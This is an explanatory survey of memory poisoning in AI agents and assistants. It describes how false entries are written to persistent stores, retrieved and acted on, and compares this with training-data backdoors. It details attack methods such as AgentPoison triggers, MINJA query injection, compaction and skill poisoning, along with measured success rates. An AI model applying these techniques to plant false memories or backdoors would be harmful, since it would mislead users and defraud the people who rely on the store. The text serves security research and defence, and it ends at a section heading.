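# Poisoning of persistent memory and identity records in AI systems

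## What do AI systems store about themselves and their users?

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an AI system to store false or hostile content, which the system reads and acts on in a later session. The content goes into the system's persistent store, which is everything the system keeps after a session ends and reads again later. Depending on the system, the store may contain a user's diet, the steps of a task the system has completed before, the name of the person whose orders it should follow, or measurements of that person's face.

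### Why a language model needs a store

A large language model takes in text and predicts the text that follows. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its predictions, and ordinary use doesn't change them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats such a model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p, returns an answer a, and retains nothing for the next call. A chatbot can follow a conversation because the program around the model resends the earlier messages with each new one. The program stops sending them when the user opens a new conversation.

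Developers who want continuity therefore keep notes outside the model. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes three places where information can be stored: the weights, the context window (the limited amount of text the model can take in at once), and any external storage the product adds. According to Lin, people confuse the three. Some believe that the model has learned from their chats, while others design systems as if nothing carried over. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes external memory as a way to avoid putting every earlier fact and unfinished task in the prompt.

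An AI system's external notes are far easier to change than its weights. Anyone who can add a sentence to the notes may alter how the system behaves later without changing the model.

### One preference, from writing to retrieval

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies memory poisoning in agents, which are language models with tools to send email, run programs or edit files. It defines an agent's memory system as M = (S, W, R), where S is the persistent store. The write function W takes the context of a session and produces an update to the store. The retrieval function R takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries.

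A harmless preference shows how the three parts work together. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a vegetarian user. If she mentions her diet while asking for a lunch idea, W runs on the conversation and adds the entry "the user is vegetarian" to S. A month later, she asks for a week of dinners in a new conversation. R takes her request and returns the entry, and the program places both in the prompt. The model suggests dinners without meat because the entry is in its prompt, not because it learned anything from the first conversation.

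Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the same sequence as two equations. With S for the store, they are:

S′ = S ∪ W(U, S)

y = G(U′, R(U′, S′))

U is the input in the first session, U′ is the input in the later one, G is the model that generates a reply, and y is the reply. U consists of the user's query q and any accompanying document d, such as a web page or an email. The write function W processes both, so text written by a stranger can reach it along with the user's own words.

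In some assistants, the model saves memories by calling a tool during the conversation, while in others a separate memory manager, such as the Mem0 software, processes the conversation and selects what to keep. Many systems retrieve memories by searching for entries whose meaning resembles the new request, but some load a whole file. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, an entry saved by the HERMES agent appears in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) from the next session onward.

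In their survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a step between writing and retrieval, which they call evolution. In this step, the system merges duplicate entries, resolves contradictions and discards what seems to be of little use. After a few rounds, an entry may not match any sentence that anyone wrote. That makes its provenance, the record of where it came from and who authorised it, harder to reconstruct. Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust mechanism for tracking provenance. They also distinguish several write channels, the routes by which content passes from a session into the store.

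### Facts, experience and procedures

Long-term memory is the part of the store that holds material for an agent's later use. Dash and colleagues divide it into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a user's preference or a company's refund policy. Experience memory records what the agent did before and how it turned out, so that the agent can repeat successes and avoid failures. Procedural memory holds reusable step-by-step instructions that the agent loads when a matching task comes up.

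The terminology is not settled. Dash and colleagues credit their division to Hu and colleagues, but the two differ. Hu and colleagues' third category is working memory (the temporary workspace of a single task), and they classify skills as experience. The difference matters little for most purposes, but procedures are worth treating separately because a false procedure already contains the steps that the agent will carry out, whereas a false fact has to influence the model's reasoning before it does harm.

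### Records of who is who

Some entries establish who the agent is, whom it serves, and how it recognises that person. OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer, keeps the first two kinds of entry in ordinary text files. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, call it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026. It has full access to the machine and can connect to services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe. Its owner talks to it through messaging apps. The table follows the file descriptions in OpenClaw's own documentation, *Agent workspace*, and adds the three classes into which Wang and colleagues sort the files.

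| File | Contents | Kind of record | Class in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | The agent's description of itself | Identity |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and style | The agent's description of itself | Identity |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | The agent's rules | Identity |
| USER.md | The owner's stable preferences, relationships and current projects | Record of the owner and contacts | Identity |
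| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and short summaries | Factual and experience memory | Knowledge |
| skills/ | Instructions and scripts for particular tasks | Procedural memory | Capability |

There are also daily logs, one file for each day, from which the agent can fetch details.

Some of the files reach the model more often than others. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues described all of them as loading at the start of every session. According to the current documentation, SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and USER.md still load every time, but MEMORY.md should load only in the owner's main private session and not in group chats, and the agent looks up older daily logs on demand. A false line in USER.md would therefore reach the model in every session, while the same line in an old log would have no effect until a search found it.

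The agent updates these files as it learns, and the owner can edit them by hand. Most of them influence the agent only because the model reads them. OpenClaw notes, for instance, that the section of AGENTS.md on tools is guidance and does not control which tools are available. But a skill folder may include scripts, and Wang and colleagues point out that these run directly on the computer without the model inspecting them. If two skills have the same name, the one in the workspace takes precedence over copies installed elsewhere. Login credentials and the program's configuration are stored in a separate directory, so what the agent reads about its owner can disagree with what the software permits.

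A system that recognises people by their bodies or habits needs a third kind of identity record, the reference profile. This is a stored description of a user's face, fingerprint or normal behaviour, which the system compares with each new reading. When a user enrols in Face ID, for example, the phone computes and stores mathematical representations of the face. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, it discards the images from normal operation immediately after the calculation. In simplified terms, the phone later unlocks if the similarity between a new reading and the stored template reaches a set threshold. Because the result depends on the template as much as on the new reading, someone who could alter the template could change whom the phone accepts.

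Apple protects this record much more closely than OpenClaw protects its text files. The phone encrypts the template so that only the Secure Enclave, a security processor separate from the main one, can use it. The matching also happens there. According to Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025), other apps are notified only whether the match succeeded. The phone may still change the template by adding newly accepted readings to it, a process known as template update.

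### What commercial assistants keep

The large commercial assistants keep long-term memory too, and their designs have changed quickly. ChatGPT started in April 2024 with saved memories, short entries written during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that composes a memory from past chats, and in June 2026 it began to release a new system built on that process. Anthropic has gone roughly the other way with Claude. The older version summarised a user's chats once every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the current version saves separate topics during the chat and makes them available in the next conversation. Google reports that Gemini draws on past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps, and that users can also add entries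 by hand in the settings.

An assistant may answer without reading its whole store. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that seems likely to improve the reply, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and Claude searches old chats through a separate tool call that the user can see. In both products, a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

The sources that memory draws on matter for security. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail, and anyone who knows the user's email address can send text to that inbox. Whether that text becomes a stored memory depends on the write function, but the assistant still reads text written by people other than the user.

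### Who else consults the store

Other systems or people may also rely on the records that a system keeps. A downstream monitor is software, another model or a human reviewer that later uses stored records to judge whether a person or an action is suspicious. For example, a bank's fraud filter compares a payment with the customer's past spending. Similarly, a second model could check an agent's outgoing email against the owner's recorded contacts, or a security analyst could read the agent's notes after an alarm.

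Such a monitor compares current activity with a record of normal activity. If the record is false, the monitor may treat an intruder's action as routine, or it may flag the rightful user, the person entitled to give the system orders or to be recognised by it.

### Prompt injection and the usual attacker

Prompt injection is the older and better-known attack on language models. The attacker puts text in material that the model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In the indirect form, the attacker hides it in a web page, document or email that an assistant may later open. The attack works because, as Dash and colleagues explain, a model receives its instructions, the user's question and the contents of a web page as one flat sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no structural boundary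 between instructions and data. Once several sources share a context window, the model also cannot reliably identify the source of each passage.

An ordinary prompt injection usually stops working when the session ends. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, who warns that a planted memory may come back weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap, since an injected instruction can make a system store a false memory. But the system may also store a plain false statement that contains no instruction, if it looks worth remembering.

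Studies of memory poisoning now commonly assume that the attacker is an outsider. In the threat model of Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker cannot see or change the weights, the system prompt or the store, and takes no part in the later conversation. The attacker controls only the document d that the user brings in, and adds text to it designed to make W store a chosen false memory m. The attack succeeds only if W writes m, R returns it in answer to a later request, and the model acts on it in the way the attacker wants.

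Dash and colleagues set nearly the same limits and add that the attacker cannot pose as the user. They criticise earlier work for assuming that the attacker could write to memory directly, which they think limits how well its findings apply to real deployments. For a reference profile, the equivalent outsider can supply readings by holding a face up to the camera or typing on the keyboard, but cannot directly access the stored template. Dash and colleagues do not study two stronger kinds of attacker, insiders who can edit the store and people who share a store with their victim.

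## How does poisoning a store differ from poisoning training data?

Researchers studied poisoned models years before assistants had long-term memory. In training-time poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data used to train a model's weights, usually to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and then does what the attacker wants.

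Training-time poisoning changes the model, while memory poisoning changes the store and leaves the model unchanged. In the equation for a later session, y = G(U′, R(U′, S′)), the model is G and the store is S′. Both kinds of poisoning can cause harm long after the attacker has gone, which may be why they share a name.

### One payment account, two routes

Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to handle its bills, and an attacker wants the assistant to give the attacker's account number whenever someone asks where to pay a certain supplier.

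To do this through training data, the attacker has to get the false number into text that a developer collects. He could publish pages that print it next to the supplier's name, or take over pages that developers already use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that some publishers distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. He then waits while the developer filters the text, trains the model, trains it further to be helpful and safe, and releases it. If the false number survives these steps, the model may give it to anyone who asks about the supplier.

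To attack through the store, the attacker emails the firm an invoice with new bank details. The assistant reads the invoice while summarising the inbox, and the write function W saves the new account number as a useful fact. A month later, the bookkeeper asks where to pay the supplier. The retrieval function R returns the entry, and the model copies the attacker's number into its answer. The attack doesn't affect other customers of the same assistant.

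| | Poisoned training data | Poisoned store |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | An entry outside the model |
| When | Before release, or during later fine-tuning | During ordinary use, with effect in a later session |
| Access the attacker needs | A way into the developer's training data | A way to put content in front of the victim's assistant |
| Hostile material | About 250 documents for a simple backdoor, in models of up to 13 billion parameters | One successful write |
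| Victims | Potentially everyone who uses the model | Whoever relies on that store, often one person or firm |
| Can a person read the change? | Not by inspecting the weights | Usually, if the store holds text |
| How to undo it | Retrain the model, or train it further with uncertain results | Delete the entry and any copies |

An attacker can poison either training data or a memory store without breaking into the system. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control over training data from "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that a system reads while running. The outside attacker in the memory studies has only resource control. For the payment fraud, he therefore needs to know the firm's email address, but not which model the assistant uses or who trained it.

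### How much hostile text training takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. One 2024 study assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of it. Developers train larger models on more text, so poisoning a large model seemed to require an impractical amount of hostile material.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the weights described above) from scratch. The standard training set had about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also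 trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text to see whether more clean text would dilute the poison. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

The backdoor was deliberately simple, and a model that learned it would write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50.

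The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have needed to supply 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many. Souly and colleagues note that larger models see more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn, which may explain why the number of documents required hardly changes with model size.

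Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. How well this worked depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data, which the team varied from 0.1% to 5%. The model needed more poisoned examples when each training batch contained many of them, perhaps because it then had fewer updates in which to learn. The team also used fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern.

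The payment fraud might take more than 250 web pages. That figure counts documents that reach the training set, which the study's attacker could write as he liked. A real attacker would lose some to the developer's selection and filtering. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the number may not stay constant for much larger models. The planted behaviours were also narrow. Writing gibberish after a trigger is probably easier to learn than giving one exact account number in answer to an ordinary question, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents.

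Their most serious caveat is that they didn't test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, would survive the next stage, when developers train the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how fast depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

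According to Dash and colleagues, memory poisoning requires one successful write. Pulipaka and colleagues showed in experiments on assistants that the entry can come from a single document, web page or code repository. One write affects only one store, whereas 250 poisoned training documents might affect every user of a model. Thousands of assistants may read the same hostile web page, but each has to save the false entry separately and retrieve it later. An attacker targeting one firm would therefore do better to poison the store. Poisoning training data would only make sense for someone who wanted to reach many people and could wait.

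### Reading the change and removing it

A stored memory is usually a sentence. Microsoft (2026) shows how Copilot, its assistant for office software, lists memories as saved facts that the user can read. But a user who reads a false entry may not recognise it as false. In the payment case, the bookkeeper would see a supplier's name and a plausible account number. To find the fraud, she would have to compare the number with a record that the attacker hadn't touched. The assistant is no better able to detect the fraud because, as Microsoft explains, it treats an injected entry as the user's own preference.

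Nobody can read a backdoor in a model's weights the way they can read an entry in a store. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they would audit open-source software. Researchers are trying to identify the internal features that correspond to a backdoor, but ordinary customers don't have the tools to do this and usually can't access the weights.

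The two attacks also differ in how they can be undone. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* describes how operators can disable or purge an assistant's memory. The bookkeeper can delete the false entry in seconds, although copies may remain in summaries or other files. A developer who finds poisoned training data can remove it from the dataset, but the trained model keeps what it has learned. The developer then has to retrain the model without the poisoned data or try machine unlearning, which is a set of techniques for removing the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. Only the developer, or someone else who holds the weights, can do either.

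### Why tests of the model miss a poisoned store

Before release, developers test a model on a large set of prompts, with a store that is either empty or holds entries the testers wrote. They are examining G with a clean S. The false account number is in the firm's own S′, which the assistant may not write until months after the tests. Even a perfect score therefore gives the firm no information about what its assistant will later read from the store.

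Tests can also miss a backdoor if none of the prompts contains the trigger. More varied prompts might expose it because the faulty behaviour is in the model under test, but they can't expose a false entry that isn't loaded.

Retraining fails for the same reason. It produces a new model, G*, but the next session becomes y = G*(U′, R(U′, S′)), with the same poisoned store. If the firm switches its assistant to a newer model or a competitor's and keeps the old memory files, the false number carries over. The new model may even use its memory more reliably than the old one did. To find the entry, someone has to inspect the store, or test the assistant with that store loaded by asking a question that makes R return the entry.

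The reverse also holds. Erasing every memory does nothing about a backdoor in the weights.

### Where the line blurs

Face recognition is harder to place, because the stored record takes part in the learning. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, distinguish two kinds of poisoning in such systems. The attacker can poison the neural network that turns a photograph into a set of numerical features, or he can poison the user's template. The manufacturer trains the network in advance and installs it on the device, whereas template update can change the template while the device is in use. If T is the template and x is a newly accepted reading, the updated template is

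T′ = T ∪ {x}

Updating a face template has the same form as updating a text memory, S′ = S ∪ W(U, S). Template poisoning also resembles memory poisoning in that the attacker needs no access to the network's training and the damage is confined to one user's device. In other ways it is closer to training-time poisoning. The template is a set of numbers that no one can check by eye, and the attacker generally needs a series of readings to shift it, because each reading has to resemble the current template closely enough to pass. The system also decides whom to accept by comparing faces with the stored examples, so adding examples is in effect a small amount of training. The distinction disappears in a system that fits a separate statistical model to each user's typing and keeps refitting it, because the reference profile is the learned model.

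Document collections are another borderline case. Many companies connect a language model to a search system that finds relevant passages in their own files and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model reads the files much as it reads its memories, but it didn't write them, so an attacker who can add a file to the collection doesn't need to get the model to write anything. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 paper by Zou and colleagues, in which an attacker poisons the collection to get chosen answers to specific questions. They add that a later method, Phantom, needs only one document.

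In the payment case, the attacker would place a file with false bank details for the supplier in a folder that the firm's assistant searches. The search has to return the file when the bookkeeper asks her question, and the model has to use its details instead of those in any genuine invoice the search also returns. The model's weights stay the same, a person can read the file, and deleting it removes the source of the false answer. But everyone who searches the folder is exposed, which may mean a whole company. And if the assistant saves the answer to its long-term memory, the false number will remain there after the file is deleted.

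Session logs could carry poison from the store into the weights, because developers sometimes fine-tune a model on records of how people have used it. Suppose that a false entry leads an assistant to recommend the attacker's account in many sessions, and the developer then trains a new model on those logs. The new model might learn the recommendation itself, and deleting the original entry would not remove it from the model. This is an inference, not a documented attack, but the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues make it plausible, because a large quantity of clean examples did little to dilute the poisoned ones. The effect would depend largely on how the developer prepared the logs. If the examples included the retrieved memory, the model might learn only to repeat what is in its prompt, which it does already. If the developer removed the memory and kept the question and answer,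 the model would have to learn the account number to reproduce the answer.

### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify memory poisoning

Three organisations publish classifications that security teams use as checklists, and they don't agree on where memory poisoning belongs.

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 defines a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during its training stage. Memory poisoning doesn't fit that definition. The nearest category is indirect prompt injection, an attack on a system already in use, and Vassilev and colleagues place the poisoning of document collections there. They mention that agents may have memory, but their index of attacks has no entry for it. A company that used the taxonomy's poisoning entries as a checklist would check its training data and its suppliers' models, but could overlook stored memories.

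MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has a separate entry for memory in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The entry is one of two subtypes of *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080), which covers attempts to change an agent's behaviour persistently through the context that its model reads. The *Memory* subtype covers entries that last into future chat sessions, which MITRE notes an attacker can plant by direct or indirect prompt injection. Its definition uses the phrase "changes to the LLM" for what persists, which is loose wording, since the model itself stays the same. The *Thread* subtype covers hostile instructions that remain in one conversation. A thread can stay open over several sessions, and in a service with shared threads it can affect several users, so a saved thread is also a persistent store in the sense used here. Microsoft calls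 AML.T0080 "Memory Poisoning", but in ATLAS that number belongs to the broader technique.

MITRE ATLAS lists planted documents separately, under AML.T0099, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*. This entry covers content that an attacker leaves where an agent's tools will retrieve it, including false information and hidden instructions. The poisoned folder in the payment example would fall under it. If the assistant then saved the false number, the attack would fall under the memory entry too.

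OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, lists the two kinds of poisoning separately. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes "Data and Model Poisoning", according to an OWASP overview, and its list for agentic applications includes ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning". OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, explains that the entry concerns agents that carry untrusted input forward instead of only processing it. Besides remembered facts, the post counts configuration files and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in an agent's work, as places where an attacker's content can persist. By that account, a team that checked only the memories shown to the user would miss part of the store.

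## How does false content enter an agent's memory and change what it does later?

An attack through memory has three stages. The system must write the false entry to its store, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it. The write rate, retrieval rate and action rate measure how often an attack gets through each stage. If each rate counts only the attempts that passed the stage before, multiplying them gives the rate for the whole attack:

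end-to-end rate = write rate × retrieval rate × action rate

An attack that gets through each of three stages 80% of the time succeeds in about half of all attempts. Researchers use "attack success rate" for both single stages and the whole chain, so two papers can report the same percentage for attacks with very different overall success rates.

### The first attacks

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) described in *AgentPoison* what they call the first backdoor attack on an agent's long-term memory. They assumed that the attacker could write entries to the memory store, and worked on getting the agent to retrieve them.

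Many agents save past tasks as pairs of request and solution, and look up the pairs closest to a new request. To compare texts, a separate model converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another. AgentPoison searches for a short trigger phrase x that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of this space. The search minimises

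L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x)

L_uni falls as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary requests, L_cpt falls as those with the trigger move closer together, and λ sets the balance between the two. The attacker's entries also contain the trigger, so they lie in the same region, and a request with the trigger retrieves them first. Requests without the trigger fall outside that region and get normal answers.

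The team tested the attack on agents for driving, question answering and health records. With fewer than 0.1% of entries poisoned, the agents retrieved a poisoned entry 82% of the time, and the whole attack worked 63% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80%, which is closer to the retrieval figure. The attacker also has to get the trigger into someone's later request, which is difficult for an outsider.

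Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, found a way to poison an agent's memory by asking it questions. Their attack, MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory. Suppose the attacker wants a health-record agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. He asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a claim that A's records are now stored under B. The agent reasons from that claim and saves the question together with its reasoning. The attacker then asks again with a shorter version of the claim. The agent retrieves its earlier reasoning as an example and fills in the missing part of the claim. After four or five rounds, the claim has disappeared from the question, and the memory contains a normal-looking question with false reasoning attached. When a clinician later asks about patient A, the agent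 retrieves that entry and follows its reasoning.

Across three agents, MINJA succeeded in writing false records to memory 98.2% of the time on average, and the agents followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of later questions about the victim. But the memory started out empty or with four records, and the team mixed the attacker's 10 or 15 questions with only 30 to 50 ordinary ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, a January 2026 study of health-record agents, argues that deployed systems differ because they accumulate many legitimate queries, retrieve varying numbers of memories and serve many kinds of user.

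One of MINJA's tests supports the objection. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on the hospital database MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. A busy hospital would pass 100 queries quickly. On a second medical database and a shopping site, the rate stayed above 80%. The team suggests that questions to MIMIC-III are short and much alike, so an agent searching for similar records is more likely to retrieve ordinary ones instead of the attacker's.

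### Four ways to write to memory

Dash and colleagues study what an outside attacker can do when an agent reads something the attacker wrote. They identify four channels for writing to the agent's memory, which differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

**Explicit instruction.** The agent reads an instruction to remember something and saves that content to memory. This works because the model cannot separate instructions from data. In one example, a web page contains a note for future sessions that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication (the second check after a password), and the agent skips it from then on. The instruction can also be conditional, so that the agent writes to memory only after the user gives a common reply such as "yes".

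**Standing retention policy.** Many system prompts tell the agent to save relevant or important information, so the agent judges everything it reads against that rule. The rule is so vague that a false statement can satisfy it as easily as a true one. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network document that describes re-entering one's password at a certain address as standard procedure for keeping the Wi-Fi connection. The agent stores this as network policy. Because the sentence contains no command, detectors that look for commands tend to miss it. An attacker can also write a fake record of a past task in the same format as the agent's own task records, so that the agent stores it and later repeats the procedure.

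False content can enter an agent's memory during compaction. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, or when a session ends, the agent summarises what happened and saves the summary. The prompt for this step typically doesn't instruct the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, and the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker can therefore get a claim into the summary by repeating it throughout a document, in the same or different words. He can also make the document long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context window.

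**Saving experience as a skill.** Some agents write up the steps of a task as a reusable skill after they complete an unfamiliar task, recover from an error or receive a correction. If the attacker's material added a step to the task, that step becomes part of the skill, because nothing inspects the file before the agent saves it. Later revisions may then build on the bad step. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes EvoBreak, a related attack on agents that learn from experience. It uses several tasks and experiences that are harmless individually but harmful in combination, so a reviewer who checked stored experiences one at a time could approve all of them.

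In the first three channels, the attacker also benefits because his text shares a context window with the user's. Once the model selects something to save, the typical system stores it without further checks.

### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built the MPBench benchmark to measure how often attacks through these channels work. It has 3,240 cases, covering six types of attack and seven kinds of task, such as handling email, browsing the web and running scripts. Each case places one hostile passage in material that the agent processes. After the session, another language model checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The agent then gets a related request in a new session, and the same model checks whether the agent's answer or actions follow the planted instruction. The team tested OpenClaw and HERMES in their default configurations, both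 running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

The paper's second measurement, "retrieval success rate", measures how often behaviour changes after a successful write, so it covers action as well as retrieval. Multiplying it by the write rate gives the success rate for the whole chain, from write to action.

| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: written | Acted on after writing | Whole chain | HERMES: written | Acted on after writing | Whole chain |
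|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Instruction | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 37% |
| Conditional command | Instruction | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70% |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59% |
| Plain false fact | Retention policy | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27% |
| Fake record of a past task | Retention policy | 31.67% | 11.72% | 4% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26% |
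| Added step in a skill | Experience to procedure | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36% |

The average write rate was 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to HERMES saving more readily. It has a more permissive retention policy, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, which hostile text can easily reach. The difference is largest for plain false facts, which HERMES stored nearly eight times as often as OpenClaw.

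The agents also load their memories differently. HERMES puts its memory in the system prompt, so a false entry reaches the model without any search. OpenClaw, according to Dash and colleagues, retrieves a memory only when the model calls a search tool. This difference widens the gap between the two agents. HERMES writes false entries about twice as often as OpenClaw, but the average attack success rate over the whole chain is about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

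OpenClaw's low figure may not apply to the files it loads automatically, such as USER.md. A false line there would reach the model without a search, much as it does on HERMES.

The OpenClaw results also show that the write rate alone is a poor guide to how well an attack works. OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, but it acted on the stored conditional commands less than a third as often, so the two attacks were about equally effective.

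The team tested only one model, so a different model might give different rates. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the hostile passage arrived as a labelled block with an instruction to treat it as untrusted data. Real agents don't always get such a warning, so the benchmark's rates may be too low. But a real agent might never open the attacker's message.

### False memories about the user

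Pulipaka and colleagues tested assistants against attacks that plant a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a habit of uploading exported files to a certain server. They call this sleeper memory poisoning because the memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. Their three conditions for a successful attack match the three stages above.

The attack uses a template that works with many documents and many false memories. The team found it by having one language model propose wordings and another explain why some failed, then keeping the wordings that worked best. The attacker can also reword the false memory to resemble questions the user is likely to ask, so that a search by meaning will find it. The attacker has to guess those questions but does not need access to the memory store.

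The write test used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change how the assistant talks or what it recommends, and in the other 200, how an agent uses its tools. The table gives the write rates for three of the six models, first when the model saves its own memories and then when a separate memory manager saves them.

| Model | Behaviour, model saves | Behaviour, manager saves | Agent action, model saves | Agent action, manager saves |
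|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

An older method, which hides the attacker's goal in a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to save only 4.2% of the behavioural memories, so a model that resists a simple attack may still fail against a better one. For Claude, Pulipaka and colleagues report only 15 successful writes in the 200 agent-action cases, although the 6.5% in their results table works out to 13. By either count, Claude was the most resistant model. It often refused the write explicitly, whereas other models were more likely to ignore a failed attempt without comment.

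The software around the model affects these rates too. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the team presented the documents and the memory tool in the style used for Claude or Gemini. Claude stayed fairly resistant to agent-action memories even in more permissive setups, which the team takes as a sign that its safety training helps.

The team also tried some attacks that had already worked by hand on the public websites. The attacks succeeded in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. Because of how the attacks were chosen, these results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

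### When the assistant uses the false memory

To measure the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues put false memories into stores that also held harmless ones, because using only the memories each model had saved itself would have left too few cases for Claude. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

Retrieval of the false memory depended most on how closely the new request was related to it. The retrieval rate was between 90% and 98% on every model for related requests, and between 3% and 18% for unrelated ones.

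After retrieval, the action rate for related requests ranged from 42% on GPT-5.4 to 85% on DeepSeek V4-Pro for conversational behaviour, and from 60% on Claude to 89% on Gemini for agent actions. The 60–89% range appears as a retrieval rate in the paper's introduction, but the results table and the abstract show that it is the share of retrieved memories that led to the action the attacker wanted.

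Claude rarely saved a false memory, but it acted on 60% of those it retrieved. Over the whole process, from saving a false memory to acting on it, related requests produced the attacker's intended behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversational cases, depending on the model. For agent actions the range was 3.0% to 66.0%, and the low figure is presumably Claude's. With unrelated requests, the attack worked at most 1% of the time in conversation and 5% for agent actions.

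A model that saves almost everything isn't always much easier to exploit. For conversational behaviour, multiplying the stage rates gives about 50% for GPT-5.5 (99.8% × 92% × 54%) and 40% for Claude (64.2% × 91% × 69%). These estimates are rough because the team measured the stages separately, but they suggest that GPT-5.5's higher save rate is largely offset by how much less often it acts on the memories it retrieves.

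Pulipaka and colleagues think false memories work best when they look like useful background, such as a user's preference or job requirement. The assistant can then do what the user asked and what the attacker wanted in the same answer. If the user asks for a drink to serve at a party and the assistant suggests a brand the attacker planted in its memory, the answer looks like ordinary personalisation.

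### Memory that filters and rewrites

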